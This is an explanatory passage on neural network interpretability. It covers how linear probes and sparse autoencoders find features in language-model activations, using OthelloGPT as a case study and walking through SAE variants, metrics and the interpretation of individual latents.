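# Sparse autoencoders as an unsupervised alternative to linear probes

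## Linear probes and the need to choose labels first

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are methods for finding out what a neural network represents internally. Researchers apply both mainly to language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property, such as being a true sentence, labels examples by whether they have it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the numbers inside the network. An SAE learns a large set of patterns from those numbers without labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each pattern stands for.

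Much of the interest in both methods comes from a dispute over what language models learn. Some researchers hold that the models store a very long list of correlations between words, while others hold that they also represent the things the text is about, at least where that helps prediction. Probes have supplied much of the evidence on this, but researchers have to decide what to look for before they can use one.

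### Activations, features and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers and pass that vector through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer adds to the vector x it receives, first computing x′ = x + Att(x) and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). Att is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

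A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. The usual working assumption is that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each a is the strength of one feature and each d is that feature's fixed direction. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

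Some features have their own neuron (a single coordinate of the vector inside an MLP), but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

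Superposition is one proposed explanation. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also shows up at about 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour's direction. If features are rarely on together, this interference does little harm, and the nonlinear steps in the network can filter out much of it.

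Examining the coordinates of a model's activations one at a time will not reveal its features, and there are infinitely many other directions to try. A labelled dataset is one way to choose a direction.

### What a probe computes and how to score it

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe is ordinary logistic regression on an activation x:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output p is the probability the probe assigns to "yes". Training adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b until p matches the labels as well as possible, while the language model stays frozen. The vector w has as many entries as the activation x, so it is a direction, and the probe measures how far x points along it. With more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class. The technique began with image classifiers, where Alain and Bengio used it to see how well each layer's activations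 separated the categories.

Suppose a researcher tests a truth probe on ten sentences, four true and six false. The true ones get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the false ones get 0.6, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags five sentences as true, three of which are true. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that are true, is 3/5 or 0.6. Its recall, the share of true sentences that it flags, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

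AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The 4 true and 6 false sentences form 24 such pairs, and the true sentence scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5. These measures are used because accuracy can be high even when a classifier does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. Here, a probe that called every sentence false would have an accuracy of 60% but a recall of zero.

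### OthelloGPT and what counts as a world model

Testing whether a model represents the world is much easier when that world is a board game rather than everything people write about, because a short program can compute the game's exact state at every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can flip discs far across the board.

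Their model, OthelloGPT, is a transformer with 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The data contain no description of the board, colours or rules, and the vocabulary is 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

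Legal play alone does not show how the model produces legal moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. For Othello, this state is the board. When the network processes a game's moves, applying the function to its activations should give the same board as looking at the game directly.

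Further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the board directly from the input. A model of which squares are empty fails this test, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared, and a linear function of the move list can detect that. Disc colours differ because they depend on the whole history of flips. The world model counts as emergent only if no equally simple function could compute it from the output, and as causal only if it affects the network's output.

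In practice, the claim that a model has a world model combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that information about the world can be decoded from the model's activations, that this information is organised like the world, and that the model uses it. Researchers have found some evidence for all three in OthelloGPT.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

The first results on decodability were discouraging for linear probes. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the error of about 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but still more than 25% wrong on the random network. They concluded that the model did represent the board, but that the representation was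 nonlinear "in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the claim about nonlinearity by changing the labels. They used the same model and trained the probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe and labels | Best accuracy across layers |
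|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

OthelloGPT predicts the moves of both players, and the rules are the same for each, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Because the turn changes at every move, the direction that indicates a black disc on one move indicates a white disc on the next. These two cases cancel when a linear probe for "black" is trained on all moves together, leaving only the difference between empty and occupied squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the other discs at random would score about 76%, which is roughly what the black-and-white linear probes scored. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining "mine or yours" with whose turn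 it is.

The evidence for a linear code had been there all along, but researchers missed it because they labelled the discs black and white. Those labels were a reasonable choice, since the rules of the game describe the discs that way. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and it is probably the best single argument for a method that does not begin with labels.

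The board result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

Training 64 probes for 64 squares doesn't show whether the information is organised like a board, because the probes could in principle point in 64 unrelated directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that uses the same components across squares and disc states. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each disc state, turns the activation into a matrix B, and scores each combination as rᵀBf. The training labels give the contents of the squares but not which squares are adjacent. Even so, about 60% of a square vector's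 nearest neighbours were true neighbours on the board, and the row and column distance between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. A control probe trained on the same boards, with random codes in place of OthelloGPT's activations, reached 24% on the latter measure, so part of the pattern comes from the statistics of the game and the design of the probe. Another control probe, trained on boards whose squares had random colours, reached 3%. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes with such vectors. They also note that one has to know which structure to look for, so this probe requires choosing a structure in advance as well as labels.

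To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can change the representation and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues edited activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Counting both wrong and missing moves, the model averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors instead of 2.72. These results would be hard to explain if the probes had found something the model doesn't use.

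Still, OthelloGPT does not rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so some shortcut must be producing them. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests the model uses both methods at once. A version trained on human championship games looks weaker. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier work in which that version accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. They take this as a sign that legal play and board decoding can both be near-perfect in a model that has probably memorised sequence statistics. "Near-perfect" overstates the decoding results for the championship model, since the lowest error Li and colleagues achieved was 9.4%, but the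 example is still a reason not to rely on decoding alone.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe finds only properties that someone has labelled. The problem was milder in the experiment on mine and yours, where the researchers had nearly the right property in mind and could correct it. When nobody has thought of a property, there is no labelled dataset to train a probe on. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT also has directions for which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 of 0.97 at the best layer. They called this encoding unexpected. They found it because they probed for it, but probing could not show how many other properties the model encoded that they had not tried.

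It is also unclear what a good score means, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, an earlier language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words.

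| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The probes look equally good in the first column, but the second shows that the nonlinear probe could have learned almost any set of tags. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although the linear probe's 71% on random tags is also high. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the control suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences.

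A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that were trained to tell true statements from false ones but failed on negation, which suggests that they had learned a correlate of truth in their training examples. Probes for language learners' proficiency have the same problem. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on an agreement score when the test texts resembled the training texts, but by only 0.043 when they did not. The probes had probably relied on the language and topic of the texts.

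Even when a probe finds the right property, the model may not use the information the probe relies on. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that linear maps on high-dimensional activations can pick up aspects of the world that have no effect on the output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so the model didn't need it, yet a probe could still learn to predict it. The natural way to check whether the model uses what the probe found is to edit the activations, as in the Othello work. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another test, which is to delete the probe's direction and measure how much the model's performance drops.

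To improve on linear probes, a method without labels would have to take only activations and return directions that each stand for one property, including properties no one had thought to ask about. Elhage and colleagues also want to "identify and enumerate over all features", because only a complete list would let anyone say that a model does not represent something. The directions would also have to come from what the model learned and affect its output, and removing the labels guarantees neither. Someone must still work out what each direction means, usually by comparing it with examples whose properties are known. On OthelloGPT, the method should find directions for "mine" and "yours" for each square without being given any board states.

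## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into parts

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. A network that could pass the numbers straight through would learn nothing, so an SAE has to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If activations are sums of a few feature directions, as the superposition account holds, an SAE should be able to rebuild them well by using those feature directions as its dictionary.

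*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to small Pythia models. Soon afterwards, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied them to a one-layer transformer. Most later work starts from the equations in these papers.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f with one number per latent, and the decoder turns that list into a reconstruction x̂:

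f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or has a positive strength. Each row of W_e holds the weights that determine when one latent turns on, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that latent contributes. The offset b_d represents a typical activation, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The other offset, b_e, makes individual latents easier or harder to turn on. The reconstruction is b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the same kind of sum that Elhage and colleagues used to describe superposition.

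Training minimises this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a number λ, set by the researcher, times the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the latents' strengths. A larger λ gives a sparser result and a worse reconstruction. The decoder directions must have length 1. Otherwise training could double every direction and halve every latent, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction the same.

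Sparsity depends on how many latents are active, not how strong they are. That count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, and the L1 norm serves as a substitute.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model stores three features in a two-dimensional activation, along the unit directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that an SAE uses these three vectors as both its decoder directions and its encoder weights, and that all its biases are zero.

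When only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is x = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three encoder vectors are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the latents are (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction 2d₁ is exact.

Now add the second feature at strength 1, so that x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the latents are (1.5, 0, 0). The second feature is missing from the latents because d₁ and d₂ point partly away from each other. The first feature lowers the second dot product by 1, which cancels the 1 that the second feature adds. Latents of (2, 1, 0) would reconstruct x perfectly, but the encoder does not produce them. An SAE with a perfect dictionary can therefore still decompose a particular activation incorrectly.

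Different encoder weights would fix this case. With (1, 0.58) for the first latent and (0, 1.15) for the second, the same x gives (2, 1, 0), and each feature on its own is still encoded correctly. But 2d₁ + d₃ now gives (1, 0, 0), which is worse than the original encoder's (1.5, 0, 0). No single set of weights gets both pairs right, so training will favour the more common pair.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights in the encoder and decoder, which halves the memory. This did not hurt performance on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues let the weights differ and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which makes each latent less likely to activate on the other's feature by mistake.

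Some algorithms are better than an SAE's encoder at finding the few directions that make up a vector, although the exact problem is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because a strong enough algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its own activations. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one MLP layer, so what it can extract is closer to what the model could use.

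### From text to a finished dictionary

The training run in *Towards Monosemanticity* went as follows.

1. Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They saved the MLP activations, each a vector of 512 numbers, for 250 tokens per passage. This gave 10 billion activations.
2. They shuffled the activations so that each batch mixed many different texts.
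3. They set the size of the dictionary. They tried sizes from 512 latents to 131,072, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 most closely.
4. At each training step they encoded and decoded a batch of 8,192 activations, computed the loss, and adjusted the weights and biases to lower it, keeping every decoder direction at length 1. They took a million such steps and used no activation twice.
5. Four times during training they looked for latents that had stopped turning on, and restarted them on activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.
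6. They froze the SAE. The columns of W_d were the finished dictionary.

Smaller runs are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activations and needed less than an hour on one graphics processor.

No step uses a label, and the loss does not include the language model's predictions. A latent's effect on those predictions can therefore serve as an independent check, but a latent may also capture a regularity in the text that the model never uses.

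Human judgement still influences training, though. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number they could use to judge whether a run had worked, but found none satisfactory. A measure based on information theory did not track how interpretable the latents looked. They settled on a combination of reconstruction error, how often the latents turned on, tests on toy models with known features, and inspecting latents to see whether they made sense. People were therefore already judging what latents meant when they chose the training settings, before they interpreted the final dictionary.

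### L0, loss recovered and dead latents

L0, one of the two main numbers researchers use to describe a trained SAE, is the average number of latents that are on for one activation. If a dictionary has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a typical activation is a sum of about 40 directions.

Loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs for its predictions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

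loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the prediction loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when every activation at that point is set to zero. If these losses were 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the SAE would recover 1 − 0.2/7, or about 97%.

That percentage makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction does much better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss. With the reconstructions in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, Cunningham and colleagues found that replacing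 one layer's activations with reconstructions made predictions much worse, raising perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between) from 25 to 40.

If no SAE latent corresponds to a feature, the model may not represent that feature, or the feature may be in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A missing latent is therefore not enough to show that the model doesn't represent the feature.

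A dead latent is one that no longer turns on for any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has stayed off for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died, and they cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. A latent that never turns on gets no gradient, so it can't recover by itself. To reduce the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. In their largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

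Latents can also be nearly dead. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that each turned on for about one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and they appeared to be a by-product of training with no counterpart in the transformer.

### Shrinkage and the designs that followed

The L1 penalty depends on how strong a latent is as well as whether it is on. In the first example above, where x = (2, 0), the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f when λ is 0.4 and f is the first latent's strength. The correct value, f = 2, has a loss of 0.8, but the loss is lowest at f = 1.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Training therefore pushes the latent to 1.8, although this makes the reconstruction worse without making the latents any sparser.

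This is called shrinkage. In the one-feature case, the latent is λ/2 less than the true strength, whatever that strength is, so a feature with a strength of 0.2 or less would disappear.

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes which latents are active separately from how strong they are, whereas the original encoder computes both at once. The L1 penalty applies only to the first computation, so it doesn't shrink the strengths. In typical settings, a Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE to reconstruct activations equally well. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's directions and relearned only the scale and offset of each latent, the shrinkage went away but most of the performance gap remained. The L1 penalty had apparently made the learned directions worse as well.

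The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent a threshold θ. Below the threshold the latent is set to zero, and above it the latent keeps its full value. This helps in cases like the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where a fully active feature also registers at about 0.31 on its two neighbours. An encoder with ReLU and no bias counts these neighbours as active. A bias of −0.31 sets them to zero but also lowers the true feature from 1 to 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 sets the neighbours to zero and leaves the true feature at 1. Thresholds can still fail, since a feature of strength 2 would register at 0.62 on each neighbour and exceed the threshold.

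JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. A small change to a threshold usually doesn't change the loss, because no latent lies exactly at its threshold, so there is no gradient to follow. But the loss averaged over many activations does change smoothly as the threshold moves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the activations that put a latent within a narrow window around its threshold. The threshold rises if turning those latents off would increase the reconstruction error by less than λ per latent.

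*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original architecture but changes the penalty gradually during training, a method called p-annealing. The penalty is the sum of each latent's strength raised to the power p, and p falls from 1 to 0.2. At p = 1 this is the L1 norm, and a latent of strength 2 adds four times as much to the penalty as one of strength 0.5. At p = 0.2 the two add 1.15 and 0.87, so the penalty is close to a count of the active latents. Training starts at p = 1 because starting at 0.2 makes it more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The results were about as good as those of Gated SAEs, which take more computation to train.

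The TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues have no sparsity penalty. For each activation, the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises reconstruction error alone. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly. With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, the researcher has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each.

The drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two activations, one with latents of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with latents of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps two from each, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first and one from the second. Their SAEs used anywhere from one latent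 to more than 80 per activation. The activations that used very few were mostly from the marker that opens every text, and these contain little information.

After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level. All the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use BatchTopK.

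### Why sparsity can favour combinations

These designs make the decomposition more accurate for a given number of latents, but none of them solves a deeper problem: the sparsest description of an activation may not list its features separately.

If two features with orthogonal unit directions u and v are both present at strength 1, giving each its own latent produces an L1 norm of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for the pair, pointing along (u + v)/√2, has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower with the combined latent. The relative saving is larger if the penalty counts active latents, because the pair then adds one to the count instead of two. In a TopK SAE, the combined latent frees one of the k places for another latent.

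There is a saving only if the two separate latents stay off when the combined one is on. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* that an encoder could learn this, and a commenter on the post gave an example of such an encoder. The two features are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A latent with weights (1, −1) turns on only when the first feature is present alone, and one with weights (−1, 1) only when the second is present alone. A third latent, with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, turns on only when both are present. Exactly one latent is therefore active whenever an input contains either or both features.

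Combined latents can also take the place of latents for other features. For example, suppose an SAE has room for three latents and the model has three features, the third of them rare. Two latents represent the first two features, and the last can represent either the third feature or the combination of the first two. With λ at 0.4 and all strengths at 1, a latent for the third feature lowers the loss by 0.64 each time that feature occurs. A latent for the combination lowers it by about 0.19 each time the first two features occur together. So if they occur together more than about 3.3 times as often as the third feature occurs, the SAE reaches a lower loss by leaving the third feature out of its dictionary.

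Adding latents may not solve this. Till points out that the first two features may occur in many different proportions, so the extra latents in a larger dictionary could all represent those mixtures, leaving the rare feature without a latent.

Real dictionaries contain latents that look like combinations of simpler features. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in mathematical writing and another for "the" in physics. They thought the L1 penalty might have produced these from two simpler features, one for the word and one for the subject, but that the model itself probably used some of the combinations. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics could single out the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics texts. Separate features for "the" and for physics could only raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common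 in physics, because features in their transformer affect the predictions by addition.

Till proposed penalising the SAE for having similar directions and checking whether reconstruction gets much worse, as it should if the model itself uses combined features. One commenter tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. This fits Till's view, but the trial was quick and does not show whether the resulting latents were closer to what the model uses.

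As Gao and colleagues note, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, so it would do well on the training objective without revealing anything about how the activations are built.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are meant to counter the tendency towards over-specific latents, in which general latents break up or develop gaps as dictionaries grow. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mathematics latent that splits into latents for algebra and geometry. They also describe absorption, in which specific latents take over some of a general latent's cases.

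In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary as several nested ones. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group is too small to have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, so a general punctuation latent lowers the loss more than a latent for one of those marks would. Later latents can add the details, but they cannot replace the general latent, because the smallest dictionary's reconstruction does not include them.

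Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which specific features occurred only together with a general one. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent switched off whenever a specific one was on, while the Matryoshka SAE kept it on and recovered the true directions almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, the latents' directions overlapped less, which suggests that fewer of them combined several features, though reconstruction was slightly worse. The Gemma result is more informative, because the artificial data had the kind of hierarchy that the method assumes, so success there was expected. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same latents.

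### Comparison with a linear probe

A single latent does almost the same calculation as a probe, except that it passes the weighted sum through ReLU or a threshold instead of turning it into a probability. The main difference is how the weights are learned.

| Step | Linear probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Choose a property and label examples | Choose a body of text |
| Collect activations | From the labelled examples | From millions or billions of tokens |
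| Train to predict | The label | The activation itself |
| Result | One direction for the chosen property | Thousands or millions of directions |
| Find the meaning | Intended from the start | Study the examples that turn each latent on |
| Measure success | Accuracy, F1 or AUROC | L0 and loss recovered |

The last row compares different kinds of score. A probe's score measures how well it detects a named property, whereas L0 and loss recovered describe the dictionary as a whole. An SAE can therefore do well on both without having a clean latent for any particular property. A probe is also trained on labels, so it can pick up a faint direction if the labels depend on it. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and capturing a weak or rare feature barely reduces its average error.

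The researcher no longer has to name a property in advance, but still has to choose the layer, the width of the dictionary, the sparsity and the training text.

The choice of layer determines which features an SAE can find. Gao and colleagues chose a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, expecting it to contain many features without being too specialised for predicting the next token. For their Othello and chess models, Karvonen and colleagues used the activations after the sixth layer, where linear probes were already known to recover the board state accurately. Those probes need labelled data, so labels can inform an SAE experiment even though the SAE itself is trained without them.

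There is no obvious right width for the dictionary. A wider one covers more features but also splits more of them. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented something new. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-defined quantity.

There is some disagreement about whether an SAE has a correct level of sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction error changed smoothly as they varied λ, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 does have a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes features that tend to occur together. The two findings are compatible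 if a correct value exists but can't be found from the curve of error against sparsity. In that case, researchers who compare SAEs in the usual way, by reconstruction error at a given L0, could choose the wrong dictionary.

A feature must occur often enough in the training text for the SAE to learn a latent for it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an SAE first on GPT-4o's ordinary training text and then on conversations, because the SAE was intended for use on a chat model. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A large share of the latents concerned programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code.

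## Reading and scoring the latents, from a one-layer model to GPT-4

A newly trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions. To name one, a researcher collects passages that turn its latent on, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. The researcher then checks whether the description predicts when the latent turns on in other text. In 2023 and 2024, researchers applied this procedure first to a toy transformer and later to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. It supplied most of the early evidence that SAEs find anything meaningful.

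### One latent in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary for the one-layer transformer had 4,096 latents. They set aside 168 that never activated in 100 million examples and another 292 that activated on fewer than one example in a million.

One of the remaining latents, number 3450, turns on for text in Arabic script. To check that description, they needed a way to recognise Arabic text without the SAE. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, keeps Arabic characters in blocks of their own, so they could score any string s by

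log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic text than in the training text as a whole. A rule produces the score, so it works as a label without anyone having to annotate the text.

Tokens in Arabic script make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Their share of the activating tokens rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Strong activations matter more because a latent's effect on this transformer's predictions is roughly proportional to its activation.

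"Arabic script" is a good account of the text that turns the latent on, but the latent also stays off for some Arabic text. It stayed off for several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"). When the tokenizer splits a character into several tokens, the latent usually turns on only for the last of them. Other latents turn on where this one stays off. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the Arabic score was 0.74.

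Bricken and colleagues then tested how the latent affects the transformer's output. Its direction raises the probability of tokens that make up Arabic characters, and removing it made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the transformer a list of the numbers from one to ten and held the latent at its highest observed value, the continuation fitted the latent's description. The SAE's training had not used the transformer's predictions, so it did not guarantee this match.

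Anyone inspecting this transformer neuron by neuron would have missed Arabic script, because no single neuron responds to it as the latent does. Among the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron, Arabic appeared in only one passage, for one neuron. The neuron that correlated best with the latent activates on a mixture of non-English languages.

They chose this latent partly because a simple rule can recognise Arabic. Rules worked less well for two of the other latents they tested, one for DNA sequences and one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a sample of passages where the DNA rule and the DNA latent disagreed, the latent was right in all but two cases. The rule had missed "TGG AGT", for example, because of the space. The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with its rule, mostly because the rule also picks out hexadecimal strings,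 which have their own latent. A latent and a label can match poorly because of how the label was chosen, as happened when researchers labelled Othello discs black and white.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Hand-picked latents are weak evidence about the typical latent. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, therefore rated a fairer sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A unit scored higher if he could explain it confidently and specifically, and if the explanation fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. Many neurons seem to represent one thing when judged only by their strongest examples, so Jermyn used examples from 11 intervals covering the whole range of activation strengths.

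The 412 ratings covered 162 latents and neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered a latent quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. Jermyn was the only rater and had a stake in the result, which is not ideal, but one person's taste probably doesn't explain a gap that wide.

Nobody can rate millions of latents by hand, so automated interpretation uses language models instead. Researchers at OpenAI developed the method for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE latents in four steps.

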